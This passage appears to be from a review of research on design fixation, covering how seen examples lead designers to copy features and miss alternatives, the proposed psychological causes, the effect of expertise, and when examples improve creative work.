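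Liu and Shu propose replacing each text with a random one of the same length and measuring how much of the effect remains, since that part comes from length. They also found that randomised experiments are safer than comparisons over time. In stories from one such experiment, writers who had seen an AI-generated idea still produced more similar work by all three models' measures. But a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the rest, reversed the result.

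Researchers can test whether writing style affects similarity scores by having a language model rephrase every idea, as *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) did with 400 product ideas. The test suggested that the scores mainly reflected the ideas' topics. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used categories as the main measure and embeddings as a check. Two embedding methods both showed that human ideas were more diverse than those from GPT-4o with its default prompt, but the size of the gap differed. One method gave 98.8% unique concepts for humans and 47.8% for GPT-4o, and the other gave diversity scores of 11.6 for humans and 6.9 for GPT-4o.

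Automated scores for drawings can also reward detail. In *Pencils to Pixels* (2025), an automated creativity score depended largely on the amount of ink, while experts also considered whether a drawing was easy to interpret and made good use of the shape it started from. *PainterBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between such a score and the number of inked pixels in drawings by AI agents. Language models that accept images may be better raters. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) found that they could match human judgments of visual creativity, but it did not test design tasks.

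A similarity score also doesn't show what people or models have repeated, so *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) combined quantitative analysis with a manual review, which found patterns such as recurring themes and descriptions that ignored the requested setting. For language models, researchers can also measure how much an example raises the probability of a particular answer.

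### When reuse counts as fixation

Designers often have good reasons to reuse a feature. Crilly and Cardoso note that reuse can save time and make a product easier for others to accept. In traditional crafts, a feature may work well for reasons that nobody fully understands any more. In aerospace or healthcare, a change may require new tooling, tests and certification. A designer may also deliberately explore a small range of solutions and reach original ideas once the obvious ones run out.

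Reuse counts as fixation when it meets these conditions:

- **The example caused it.** The feature, or the general approach, is more common among people who saw the example than in a control group that worked in similar detail.
- **It was unintended.** People copied a flaw that they could recognise, or a feature that they were trying to avoid, and could give no reason for keeping it. Recordings of people thinking aloud, or interviews afterwards, are better evidence of this than drawings.
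- **It narrowed the search.** People left out solutions that they could otherwise have produced, as the control group's work or their own success on a later problem can show.

A copied flaw is useful evidence of fixation but does not prove it, because people can copy a flaw knowingly. Fixation can also occur without a copied flaw, when people repeat a harmless feature without noticing.

These conditions are easier to establish for a group than for one person. In the invented bicycle rack data, 40% of the people who saw the example drew the flawed feature, but 10% would probably have drawn it anyway. If the example didn't discourage anyone from drawing the feature, it caused about three quarters of that group's flawed racks, but we can't tell which ones from the sketches alone.

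## Why a seen solution blocks others

Copying a feature and missing an alternative are separate effects. A person may draw a straw because it comes to mind easily, and may also fail to think of a better lid because the straw keeps coming to mind. Psychologists have proposed several causes for one or both effects. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles with a correct answer, which make it easy to tell when someone has missed a solution.

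### The usual use of an object

Functional fixedness is difficulty seeing a use for an object other than its usual one. The psychologist Karl Duncker studied it with the candle problem, in which people get a candle, matches and a box of tacks and have to fix the candle to a wall so that it doesn't drip wax on the floor. One solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. More people find this solution when the box is empty beside the tacks than when it holds them. The materials are the same either way, so the difference comes from seeing the box used as a container.

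In a problem by Norman Maier, two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Tying a pair of pliers to one string turns it into a pendulum that swings within reach, but people who think of pliers only as a gripping tool may miss this.

Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that functional fixedness causes design fixation, because designers can usually solve a problem with objects in their ordinary roles, such as a pump that moves water in a plant-watering device. An engineer who overlooks a wick probably knows what wicks do, but hasn't thought of using one. Duncker's and Maier's problems also contain no example solution, so findings from them cannot explain why people reproduce an example's faults.

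### A practised method

The classic demonstration of Einstellung, or persistence with a practised method, is Abraham Luchins's water-jar task of 1942. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe a problem in which people must measure 100 units of water with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once, and then fill the 3-unit jar from it twice:

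127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After solving several problems the same way, people have to measure 20 units using jars that hold 23, 49 and 3. The practised method works again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), and most people use it, although filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is quicker.

People might simply trust a method that has worked before, so Luchins added a problem that the practised method cannot solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, that method gives 42, while the short method gives 28 − 3 = 25. Many people said this kind of problem had no solution, according to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. A control group that had not seen the earlier problems solved it quickly. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice made people do worse.

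People in design experiments usually see an example once and never practise it, so their situation only loosely resembles the water-jar experiments. Perttula and Liikkanen still consider a mental set a more plausible explanation than functional fixedness or memory blocking. They think an example can change how people understand the problem, and so limit where they search for solutions. That would fit the Cambridge students' focus on bicycles.

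### Attention that stays on the first solution

The water jar experiments show that people miss the short method, but not what they are doing while they miss it. To find out, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of expert chess players. The players had to find the shortest win in a position with two solutions, a five-move sequence that good players know well and a less familiar three-move win.

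All of the players found the familiar win and said they then looked for a shorter one, but none found it. Their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar win, and they spent little time looking at the squares needed for the shorter one. A second group of similar strength saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the familiar win impossible. Everyone in that group found the shorter, three-move win.

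Bilalić and colleagues explain this blocking effect as a loop. A familiar pattern activates what a chess player knows about it, and that knowledge directs the player's attention to the pieces that fit the pattern. The player then sees mostly evidence that the first idea was right, while believing they are searching with an open mind.

In another experiment, players who had missed the shorter win got the version with the bishop moved. All of them found the shorter win this time, but they took 78 seconds on average, while comparable players who had never seen the original position took 37. Making the first solution impossible let the players find the other one, but the first solution still distracted them for a while.

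Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that the quality of a familiar move affects whether players get stuck on it. They tested 17 experts and 17 novices. In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at the part of the board involved in that move, while the nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away from it. In three other problems, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked elsewhere.

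Only one problem had a good familiar move, so something else about that position could explain part of the difference. Interviews also suggest that some players thought they had finished. Of the 16 who chose the good move, two experts and four novices had not ruled out that it led to checkmate. Eye movements are also ambiguous, because a player may look back at an area to work out how a move elsewhere will affect it.

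If the block does weaken when an idea visibly fails, design examples may be especially hard to set aside. A chess player can see why a blunder fails by working out the opponent's reply, but someone looking at a drawing of a leaky cup doesn't see it leak. This could help explain why people copy flaws in drawings while chess players avoid blunders, although no experiment here has compared the two.

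### Ideas that come to mind first

An example can also block other ideas after it is out of sight. Memory researchers have long known of a similar effect called part-list cueing. When people trying to name the American states are given some of the names first, they recall fewer of the rest. A common explanation is that the given names compete with the others for retrieval.

Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship produced the same kind of interference in word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three words and asks for a fourth that forms a phrase with all of them. For APPLE, HOUSE and FAMILY, the answer is "tree". Some people first studied the pairs APPLE-pie, HOUSE-warming and FAMILY-secret in what seemed to be an unrelated task. Smith and colleagues report that these people then solved fewer puzzles than people who had studied unrelated words or none. "Pie" can get in the way of "tree" even though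 it clearly makes no familiar phrase with HOUSE or FAMILY.

One simple model of this competition gives each idea a strength, s, and makes the chance of retrieving it on any attempt proportional to that strength:

chance of retrieving idea i = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose a designer knows five ways to keep a cup from spilling, all equally easy to remember, so each has a 20% chance of coming to mind on any attempt. The designer then sees a picture of one of them, which makes it four times as likely to come to mind as each of the others. The pictured idea now comes up on 50% of attempts and each of the others on 12.5%. The chance that a particular unpictured idea comes up at least once in five attempts falls from 67% to 49%.

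The designer still knows the other ideas as well as before, but recalls them less often because many attempts bring back the pictured idea instead. Each time it comes back, it may become even easier to recall. If the designer gives up after a few repeats, some of the other ideas never come to mind.

Two findings suggest that wrong ideas block solutions in this way. Smith and Blankenship (1989), in *Incubation effects*, gave people picture-and-word puzzles with misleading clues. The groups that improved most on a later attempt had also forgotten more of the clues. Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, had students memorise misleading words against photographs of places, then showed them the puzzles against the same photographs. Students solved more of the puzzles they had failed if they waited two or three minutes before trying again than if they retried almost at once.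 Changing the photograph also helped, but reliably only after the delay. The new photographs contained no obvious hints, so they most likely helped because they no longer brought the wrong words to mind.

People may also differ in how well they can suppress a wrong answer. *Escaping mental fixation* reports that people who show more retrieval-induced forgetting are better at overcoming fixation on word puzzles. In this kind of forgetting, recalling some items makes related ones harder to recall.

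An example can make both its specific features and its broader theme easier to retrieve. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed students hostile imaginary creatures with fangs, spikes and weapons and told them not to copy any aspect. On average, each of these three features appeared in 9% of the students' own creatures, compared with 1% in a control group. The students also drew horns, claws and protective coverings more often than the control group (12% against 3%), although no example had any of these. Of 142 people who saw hostile examples across three experiments, only four both mentioned hostility and could name at least one shared feature.

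In another experiment, some students unscrambled sentences with a mildly hostile theme instead of seeing example creatures. They drew fangs, spikes and weapons as often as students who had seen creatures with those features. A feature shared with an example can therefore come from a theme the person recently thought about, and people can follow an example's theme without repeating any of the features researchers check for.

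Direct evidence that examples displace rival ideas is rarer in open-ended tasks. In one of the made-up word experiments by Marsh and colleagues, students invented names for pastas, painkillers and chemical elements. When students saw no examples, 17% of their names had an ending typical of the category, such as the "i" in "spaghetti", compared with 11% when they had seen examples with other endings. Blocking would produce this difference, but students may also have inferred from the odd examples that the experimenters wanted odd names.

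### Failing to check where an idea came from

Blocking explains why a forbidden feature comes to mind, but a person could still reject it before drawing it. Marsh and colleagues argue that people often don't, because inventing something takes up the attention they need for source monitoring (judging where a remembered idea came from).

This explanation draws partly on an earlier study of unconscious plagiarism, in which people repeat someone else's idea believing it is new. Small groups suggested ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to give, for each topic, four ideas that had not come up before. About 20% of these ideas were repeats, an average of between one and two of the eight each person gave.

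The researchers then showed everyone a mixture of old and new ideas and asked where each had come from. Plagiarism on this test ranged from less than 1% to a few percent. People therefore had information in memory that could have prevented many of the repeats, but did not use it while inventing. The test was easier than inventing, though, because being asked for an idea's source prompts a check that people have to remember to make for themselves when they invent.

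The made-up word experiments tested the same explanation by forbidding specific features. Students saw six invented words for a category, all following the same three rules. The words for fruits, for example, had one syllable and three letters and ended in D. Students were then asked to invent words for two more fruits without using any aspect of the examples. On average, 37% of their words followed a given rule, compared with 16% in a control group.

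In a later experiment, 21 students could still see the examples while they worked, and 23 could not. When asked afterwards to state the rules, the students who could still see the examples got 53% of them right and the others got 43%, but the two groups had followed the rules about equally often (29% and 28%). Marsh and colleagues conclude that people failed to use what they knew.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Students could state only about half of the rules, and the averages do not show whether they broke the rules they knew or the ones they had missed. The students who could see the examples provide better evidence, because they could have looked up and compared at any time.

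Perttula and Liikkanen object that researchers studying unconscious plagiarism ask people about their sources only afterwards, which reveals little about what people think while they design. Some copying is also deliberate. In their study, 16 students thought aloud while designing plant-watering devices. The students openly built on an earlier idea for more than half of their designs, whether or not they had seen examples.

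### Examples that use up the obvious answers

Perttula and Liikkanen propose a different reason why examples reduce variety, which they call the sampling probability effect. People tend to produce common ideas first. If the examples already include some of those ideas, people who have seen them cannot add them as new, while the control group can. The people who saw the examples will then seem to have a narrower range of ideas, even if the examples have no effect on their memory or attention.

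Suppose someone would normally think of eight kinds of watering device, three of which appear in the examples. If the researchers don't count those three, the person's score drops to five even though their thinking has not changed.

To test this, Perttula and Liikkanen sorted the parts of the students' watering devices into categories, such as different ways to store or release water.

| Average per student | Saw examples | Control group |
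|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 9.38 | 8.75 |
| All solution categories | 12.88 | 13.00 |
| Categories counted as new | 6.00 | 13.00 |

Perttula and Liikkanen reasoned that unconscious conformity would make the example categories more common among students who had seen them. Those categories were not significantly more common, but the number of new categories fell by more than half. They concluded that sampling explained the difference.

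However, the fall seems to come from how the researchers counted. They apparently removed the examples' categories only for the students who had seen the examples. The control group's figure is 13.00 in both rows, even though its designs also used categories from the examples. On the full count, the two groups explored the same range, so there was no overall loss of variety for either account to explain.

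A fairer test would count the categories in each group's designs after excluding those in the examples. The two groups should have about the same number left if the examples only used up obvious answers, but the students who saw the examples should have fewer if the examples blocked other ideas. The published averages don't include this count for the control group.

The study was also too small to rule out conformity. It could reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more. For example, separate water tanks appeared in 55% of ideas from students who saw the examples and 47% of ideas from the control group, a difference that could be chance or a real but modest effect.

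In another study, Perttula and Liikkanen gave examples to half of the participants at the start and to the other half after 20 minutes. Those who saw them first covered fewer new categories. Sampling and blocking both predict this result, sampling because the other half had 20 minutes to use the obvious ideas themselves, and blocking because they spent that time without interference.

Sampling also cannot explain why people copy unusual features, such as the antennae in Smith and colleagues' first experiment. If examples only used up likely answers, there would be no reason for an unlikely one to become more common.

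### What each cause predicts

The table lists what each cause would lead us to expect in a design task. The predictions for functional fixedness are the most speculative, because the standard problems used to study it don't include example solutions.

| Cause | After a delay | After a warning | With the example out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional fixedness | Weaker as the recent use fades | Helps if it suggests another use | No clear prediction |
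| Practised method or biased attention | Lasts while the problem still brings the method to mind | A general request to look further does little | Little change |
| Memory blocking | Weaker as the example fades | Helps people reject an idea, but not find a rival | Weaker, but only with time |
| Poor source monitoring | As strong or stronger, since people may forget the source first | Helps if it makes people check | More copying, since people cannot compare |
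| Sampling | No change | Fewer obvious ideas left to offer | No change |

The evidence on whether a delay weakens fixation is mixed. Word puzzles became easier after a few minutes, as memory blocking predicts. In the made-up word experiments, students who invented words straight after studying each category followed its rules 21 percentage points more often than the control group. When students studied all six categories first, the difference was only 4 points, though learning the other words may have caused some of that drop. Smith and colleagues found that fixation did not weaken significantly after 23 minutes when people designed toys and creatures. This may be because a request to draw a creature brings the example creatures back to mind.

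The effects of warnings fit a combination of causes better than any single one. The chess players were clearly told to find the shortest win and still missed it, as biased attention would predict. Specific warnings have mostly worked better than vague ones, which fits poor source monitoring. Warnings also failed to widen the Cambridge students' focus beyond bicycles, and memory blocking would predict that failure.

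If people copy examples because of poor source monitoring, they should copy less when the examples stay in view. In two tests of this prediction, Landau and colleagues found less copying, but Marsh and colleagues found no difference, possibly because spelling rules are too hard to spot even when the examples are visible.

Memory blocking and poor source monitoring together explain the most about fixation. An example's features come to mind too easily, and people absorbed in inventing use them without noticing where they came from. Biased attention probably adds to the problem when the first solution seems to work. Sampling could account for some of the lost variety, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much.

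## Whether expertise protects designers

If people fixate because an example comes to mind too easily, experience could weaken or strengthen fixation. Experienced designers know more solutions that can compete with a pictured one, but they have also used some solutions so often that those come to mind first. The simple retrieval model from the discussion of memory blocking allows for both effects. In the spill-proof cup example, a picture made one of five equally familiar ideas four times as strong, so it came up on 50% of attempts. If a professional knows ten equally familiar ideas, the pictured one comes up on 31% of attempts. But if the pictured idea was already the professional's favourite, four times as strong as each of the others, the picture makes it sixteen times as strong, and it comes up on 64% of attempts.

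Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, found that knowledge can hurt performance. The study used three-word puzzles, some of which suggested a wrong answer to anyone who knew baseball well, and baseball experts did worse on these than people who knew little about the game. But Wiley built the puzzles to mislead experts, and in a design task expertise might help people see what is wrong with an example.

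Expertise could protect designers by helping them spot an example's flaws, think of alternatives to it, or notice that it is influencing them. A designer can have one of these abilities without the others, and most experiments test only one or two.

### Examples that match a profession

Early attempts to repeat Jansson and Smith's result mostly failed. Participants in those attempts came from other design professions and had less experience, and some of the apparent fixation seemed to come from products they already knew. In *Fixation Effects*, Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) tried to separate these explanations. They chose a problem from the original study to limit the influence of familiar products, and recruited designers with the same background and experience as the original participants, along with designers from other disciplines. They also added a second picture, which showed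 a different solution.

The original picture produced clear fixation in designers from the original discipline but had no effect on designers from other disciplines. The new picture had no effect on any of the designers.

Purcell and Gero (1996), in *Design and other types of fixation*, reviewed this series of experiments, in which mechanical engineers fixated and industrial designers did not. They proposed that professional training makes designers more likely to fixate on an example that uses principles their discipline teaches. A mechanical engineer may accept a familiar kind of mechanism as a sound starting point, while an industrial designer may not see it as a natural one.

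The 1993 results fit this proposal but don't test it strongly. The new picture may have failed to cause fixation because its features were dull or hard to notice, regardless of the principles it used. A better test would include a picture that fixates industrial designers but not engineers, and neither picture did that.

Purcell and Gero's proposal also has trouble explaining fixation in people with no design training. Chrysikou and Weisberg's undergraduates had none, yet they fixated on example designs for a bicycle rack and a coffee cup. Purcell and Gero could reply that everyone knows about cups and racks, so the examples matched what the students knew. This would preserve the general idea that familiar principles cause fixation, but it would give professional training a much smaller role.

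### Engineering academics and the peanut sheller

Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, tested people whose experience might be expected to help them resist a bad example. The experiment took place at a 2008 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, for academics interested in how engineers design. Most participants were engineering faculty, and many taught design or did research on it. In a survey before the workshop, 79% said they had consulted for industry.

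The participants had 45 minutes to design devices for shelling peanuts quickly in places such as Haiti and West Africa, where they could not count on electricity. The researchers promised a prize for the most solutions. They left out three people who had briefly seen materials meant for another group, and analysed the work of the other 31:

- nine had only the brief
- 12 also had an example solution
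- 10 had the example and a page of materials to help them get past it

The example was a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells. It could easily damage the nuts, and it was complicated and expensive to make. Linsey and colleagues reasoned that people with graduate engineering degrees would find these faults obvious, but they do not report asking anyone to identify the faults.

The page of helping materials broke the task into functions, such as getting energy to the peanut and separating it from the shell. It also listed similar actions (husking, peeling, plucking feathers) and natural sources of energy, and included a note that shelling many peanuts at once takes much more force than shelling a few.

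The table shows the main comparisons. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

| Measure | Example only, compared with control group | Example and materials, compared with example only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different ideas | Fewer (p < 0.02) | More, but not significant |
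| Share of the example's eight features used at least once | Higher (p = 0.02) | Lower, suggestive (p = 0.08) |
| Share of designs with a petrol engine | Higher (p = 0.05 across all three groups) | Lower, suggestive (p < 0.08) |
| Kinds of energy source | No significant difference | More, suggestive (p = 0.09) |

The academics who saw only the example had fewer ideas than the control group, used more of the example's features, and repeated those features more often. Individual totals ranged from 1 to 43 repetitions, and the three groups differed significantly, but Linsey and colleagues do not report a separate test for each pair of groups.

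The petrol engine is less convincing as a planted flaw than the straw on the coffee cup, because the brief ruled out electricity but not petrol, and a few people in the control group used petrol engines too. An academic who drew one may have judged it acceptable. The result is therefore good evidence that expertise did not stop people from following the example, but weaker evidence that they followed it against their own judgment.

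Linsey and colleagues conclude that the helping materials reduced fixation. On every measure, the group given these materials showed less fixation, but none of the direct comparisons between the two groups that saw the example reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 10 and 12 people in these groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The list of energy sources named wind, sun, water, people and animals but not petrol, so participants may have moved away from the petrol engine because they were following the list. In that case, they would still have been influenced by what they were shown, though in a more useful way.

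The academics only partly noticed how the example affected them. In a survey afterwards, both groups that had seen it agreed that it had influenced them. Those who had seen only the example tended to think the influence was positive, while those who also had the helping materials were unsure. The difference between the groups was not significant. The second group agreed only mildly that the materials had helped, with an average rating of 2.7 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

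Linsey and colleagues take this as evidence that designers, even those who study design professionally, misjudge the effect of examples. The survey doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the experiment measured how many ideas participants had and how much they borrowed, but not how good their designs were. A participant who thought the press had led to one better machine could have been right. But participants couldn't compare their work with what they would have drawn without the picture, so they had little basis for judging its effect. People who believe an example is helping them also have no reason to resist it.

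### Comparing students with professionals

The peanut experiment shows that experts can fixate, but it had no novices for comparison. In *Understanding Fixation*, Viswanathan and Linsey (2011) therefore gave the same problem, example and helping materials to 19 final-year engineering students. They expected the academics to have more ideas than the students, because the academics knew more solutions, but also to fixate more on the example.

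The academics did have more ideas than the students, whether or not they had seen the example. Even academics who had seen only the example produced more than students who had seen nothing. Viswanathan and Linsey's results do not establish their other conclusion, that experts fixate more. When they analysed both sets of designs together, they found no significant difference in repeated features between any two groups. The original analysis had found a difference between academics with and without the example, but the combined analysis did not.

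Students who did not see the example still used most of its features. Viswanathan and Linsey suggest that these features were the most common solutions and so the first that students thought of. If so, seeing the example could hardly increase students' use of them, and the academics may look more fixated only because academics who did not see the example chose less obvious solutions than the students did.

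A more basic problem with the comparison is that one person scored the academics' work and another scored the students'. When the researchers compared the two raters, their scores differed by 38% on the number of ideas and 55% on the use of example features. Also, only the academics had a chance to win a prize. The gap in the number of ideas is large enough to be believable, but the data cannot show whether experts copy more or less than students.

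The results of two experiments with a simpler problem conflict more sharply. In both, people had ten minutes to list original ways of dropping a hen's egg from ten metres without breaking it. Most people think of cushioning the landing, wrapping the egg or slowing its fall. The researchers counted the ideas outside these three categories, such as training a bird to catch the egg or freezing the egg before dropping it. Some participants read that a parachute was a common solution.

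In *Resisting classical solutions*, Agogué, Le Masson and colleagues (2015) gave the problem to 39 master's students in engineering and 33 in industrial design. In *The role of Expertise in Design Fixation*, Camarda, Ezzat and colleagues (2017) gave it to 64 engineers at a French aerospace company. The engineers were about 49 years old on average and had almost 13 years of expertise.

| Average number of unusual ideas (share of all ideas) | No example | Parachute example |
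|---|---|---|
| Engineering students | 1.40 (23%) | 0.53 (11%) |
| Industrial design students | 3.19 (38%) | 1.53 (26%) |
| Aerospace engineers | 2.88 (26%) | 4.14 (38%) |

Without the parachute example, the industrial design students had more unusual ideas than the engineering students. Reading about the parachute reduced the number in both groups, and Agogué and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the reduction. Design students who had read about it had about as many unusual ideas as engineering students who had not. This result conflicts with the earlier finding that industrial designers do not fixate. Agogué and colleagues add that the design students' advantage may come from the kind of person who chooses to study design rather than from the course.

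By contrast, the aerospace engineers who read about the parachute had more unusual ideas and fewer ordinary ones (6.72 against 8.15), while their total hardly changed. Purcell and Gero's proposal would lead us to expect the reverse, since aerospace engineers probably know the problem of slowing a fall well.

Camarda and colleagues suggest that the engineers recognised the parachute as an uncreative answer and held back others like it. The brief made this easier by asking for original solutions and describing the parachute as the one "classically given". This description worked much like the list of common uses in the car-tyre experiment, which helped people who knew they should avoid those uses. The students read a similar description and did not benefit, so the description alone cannot explain the engineers' result, but experience may have helped the engineers act on it. In ordinary design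 work, examples are seldom labelled as obvious.

Part of the shift may also have occurred because the engineers considered the parachute already taken and left it out, which would have given each of them up to one fewer ordinary idea and more time for other ideas. The experiment also had no students, so the contrast comes from comparing different studies, and the engineers differed from the students in age and workplace as well as expertise. Camarda and colleagues cite an experiment by Bonnardel and Marmèche in which examples influenced expert designers but not novices.

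These studies support the idea that experts can produce more alternatives. They provide less evidence about whether experts avoid flaws, because a parachute is a good way to save an egg. The clearest evidence that experts reject bad options comes from the chess players who avoided blunders but still settled for a good move when a better one was available. If design works the same way, expertise should protect people more from examples that visibly fail than from examples that are merely adequate.

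### Blocks from a designer's own breakthroughs

Professional designers often work on a product for years, and their own earlier solutions may hold them back. Crilly and Roxana Moroşanu Firth interviewed the designers of a new hand saw, electrical plug and bicycle wheel and examined their prototypes to learn why important changes had not come earlier. They found that a breakthrough early in a project could create a block later on, and that the block was hard to overcome because it came from a breakthrough. A designer has good reasons to trust an idea that has already solved a hard problem. Leahy and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale among beginning engineers, who stayed close to their own first designs.

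The most detailed account of such a block concerns the Workmate, a folding workbench that later sold in the tens of millions. Crilly reconstructs its history in a review of professional case studies. Ron Hickman, who had a background in car design and production, built his first portable bench from two wooden beams he happened to have, and attached a traditional vice to one of them. He later noticed that the beams looked like the jaws of a vice. If one beam could move towards the other, the whole bench top would grip the work and he wouldn't need a separate vice.

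Hickman did not act on this at first because he thought the idea broke too many conventions and expected other people to reject it. His next prototype kept the two fixed beams and put a third, movable one between them. He dropped the traditional vice only later, which allowed changes that the vice had been preventing.

Before Hickman saw the resemblance, his attachment to the vice fitted Jansson and Smith's idea of "blind" adherence. Afterwards he knew about the alternative and deliberately resisted it, which is a different obstacle. Experiments that count ideas would miss this second stage, because the new bench top would already have been counted. Crilly and Moroşanu Firth likewise conclude that designers have to recognise and accept a new idea as well as produce it.

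Case studies of this kind rely on what designers remember, and researchers tend to choose successful products, so they cannot show how often experts get stuck. They can show how expert knowledge gets in the way. In another case in Crilly's review, the industrial designer Kenneth Grange was working on a British train and wanted to remove the buffers, which spoiled its aerodynamics. The engineers had always built locomotives and carriages separately, and these needed buffers for shunting, but this train would stay permanently coupled. The chief engineer knew what buffers were for, but admitted that his team had overlooked that this train did not need them.

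## When examples improve the result

Fixation experiments often use faulty examples, so they are better at detecting harm than benefit. Designers who look at existing products usually choose ones that work, hoping to improve their own designs. In *Fixation or inspiration?*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) tested whether looking at examples helps, using a meta-analysis to combine the results of separate studies statistically.

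A meta-analysis of 43 design studies found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to them and covered fewer categories of idea, as we would expect from the fixation experiments. But their ideas were also more novel, and the more people copied, the better their ideas tended to be.

Novelty and quality improved more when people saw fewer examples and when those examples were less common, and a single uncommon example helped most.

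### How a narrower search can give better ideas

An example can make a person's ideas less varied but more novel, because variety measures how much the ideas differ from each other, while novelty measures how much they differ from other people's. Suppose one designer sees no example and draws spill-proof cups with a screw lid, a snap-on lid, a sliding cover and a heavy base. These are four kinds of idea, but many other people will draw them too. Another designer is shown a soft cup that closes when you twist its rim, and draws four versions of it. All four use the same kind of idea, but hardly anyone else has thought of it. After four attempts at the same principle, the second designer may also have found a version that works well.

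Sio and colleagues explain their results similarly. They suggest that a single uncommon example may lead people to search one remote area of a problem more deeply instead of moving between different parts of it.

A simpler explanation is that a good example provides a working solution to copy. If the twisting rim seals well, anyone who copies it gets a good seal without searching more deeply. This would explain why more copying went with higher quality. It would also explain why uncommon examples increased novelty more, because a copy of a rare idea is still rare if few other people have seen the original.

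This kind of gain in novelty depends on whose ideas the researchers use for comparison. Suppose 4% of a control group draw a twisting rim, as do 60% of an equally large group that saw the example. The idea's rarity score is 0.96 when measured against the control group alone, but 0.68 when measured against both groups together. If every designer in an industry saw the same example, most of the novelty would disappear.

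If examples help by prompting a deeper search, people should improve on the example, and their designs should be better even in the parts they did not copy. Only the copied parts should be better if people are just taking a solution from the example. Researchers could test this by scoring designs with the copied features removed, or by showing some people a sound version of an unusual example and others a faulty one. A faulty example could still prompt a deeper search, but it would contain less of a working solution to copy.

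The correlation between copying and quality may also come partly from detail, since a more detailed drawing can score higher for copied features and may look more convincing to raters. The correlation therefore doesn't show that copying made the ideas better.

### Creative and ordinary examples

In *Investigation of the Effect of Creative Examples on Performance*, Wilson (2001) compared creative examples, ordinary examples and no examples. The 102 participants, all pupils at a high school in Nebraska, had 20 minutes to draw an original underwater creature. Some classes first spent 90 seconds looking at three unusual creatures, and others at three ordinary ones. Wilson told both groups not to copy the examples. The remaining pupils spent the 90 seconds thinking about the task.

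Three judges scored each drawing's novelty without knowing which group it came from. They gave points for unusual features, such as smelling through the skin, and for how strange the drawing looked overall. The average score was 32.4 for pupils who saw creative examples, 29.9 for those who saw none and 24.6 for those who saw ordinary ones.

Only the difference between creative and ordinary examples was statistically significant. It was about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. The advantage of creative examples over no examples was about a fifth of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that the choice of example matters, but not that a creative example is better than none. Wilson also assigned whole classes to each condition, so differences between classes may have affected the scores.

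The scores are also hard to interpret because Wilson used the same novelty scale to rate the pupils' work and to confirm that the creative examples were creative. A pupil could have scored well by copying the examples' unusual features, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the examples helped pupils think of new creatures.

Wilson also describes a 1996 experiment by Marsh and colleagues in which people who saw examples used more of the examples' common features in their own creatures, but did not use fewer unusual features. Independent raters judged these creatures the most creative. In that task, people seem to have added the borrowed features to their own ideas without giving up those ideas.

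*Stimulated by Novelty?* reviews other experiments on rare and common examples. In several, rare or unusual ideas led people to more original ones. In another, a large number of very common ideas increased productivity the most. These results may be compatible, because common ideas may help people produce more ideas by reminding them of many things they already know, while rare ones may lead them to new kinds of ideas. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, likewise proposed two types of example to explain why some cause fixation and others stimulate people.

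### Open and blind design contests

Online design contests let researchers study how examples affect paid work. Designers can see each other's submissions in an open contest, but only their own in a blind one. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research showing that open contests produce better work on average than blind ones, but that the work is much less original.

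*The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments* (Wooten and Ulrich, 2015) reports a field experiment with less clear-cut results. Wooten and Ulrich ran eight logo contests, each a week long, on two commercial websites, 99Designs and CrowdSpring, with prizes of about $250. The brands were invented and came in four similar pairs, such as a coffee and a tea. One contest in each pair was open and the other blind, and each website hosted two of each kind. A small panel rated new entries every day from one to five stars. Designers in the open contests could see their rivals' logos and ratings.

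The contests attracted 224 designers and 665 entries. Afterwards, two panels of 20 people from the brands' target market rated the logos from 1 to 5. Another 89 students sorted printed logos into piles of similar ones. The similarity score for two logos is based on how often students who were given both logos put them in the same pile.

| Pair of brands | Similarity: blind | Similarity: open | Average rating: blind | Average rating: open | Best logo: blind | Best logo: open |
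|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauce and salsa | 0.186 | 0.196 | 2.54 | 2.44 | 3.75 | 3.65 |
| Speakers and headphones | 0.161 | 0.217 | 2.32 | 2.40 | 3.26 | 3.70 |
| Tea and coffee | 0.164 | 0.186 | 2.51 | 2.21 | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| Dog and cat products | 0.170 | 0.210 | 2.36 | 2.45 | 3.35 | 3.40 |

In all four pairs, logos were more similar in the open contest. Wooten and Ulrich put the difference at 14% in one analysis and 20% in another. Almost all of it arose on the first day, when there were few entries to imitate. Wooten and Ulrich suggest that later designers had a wider range of logos to build on, which made any borrowing harder to detect.

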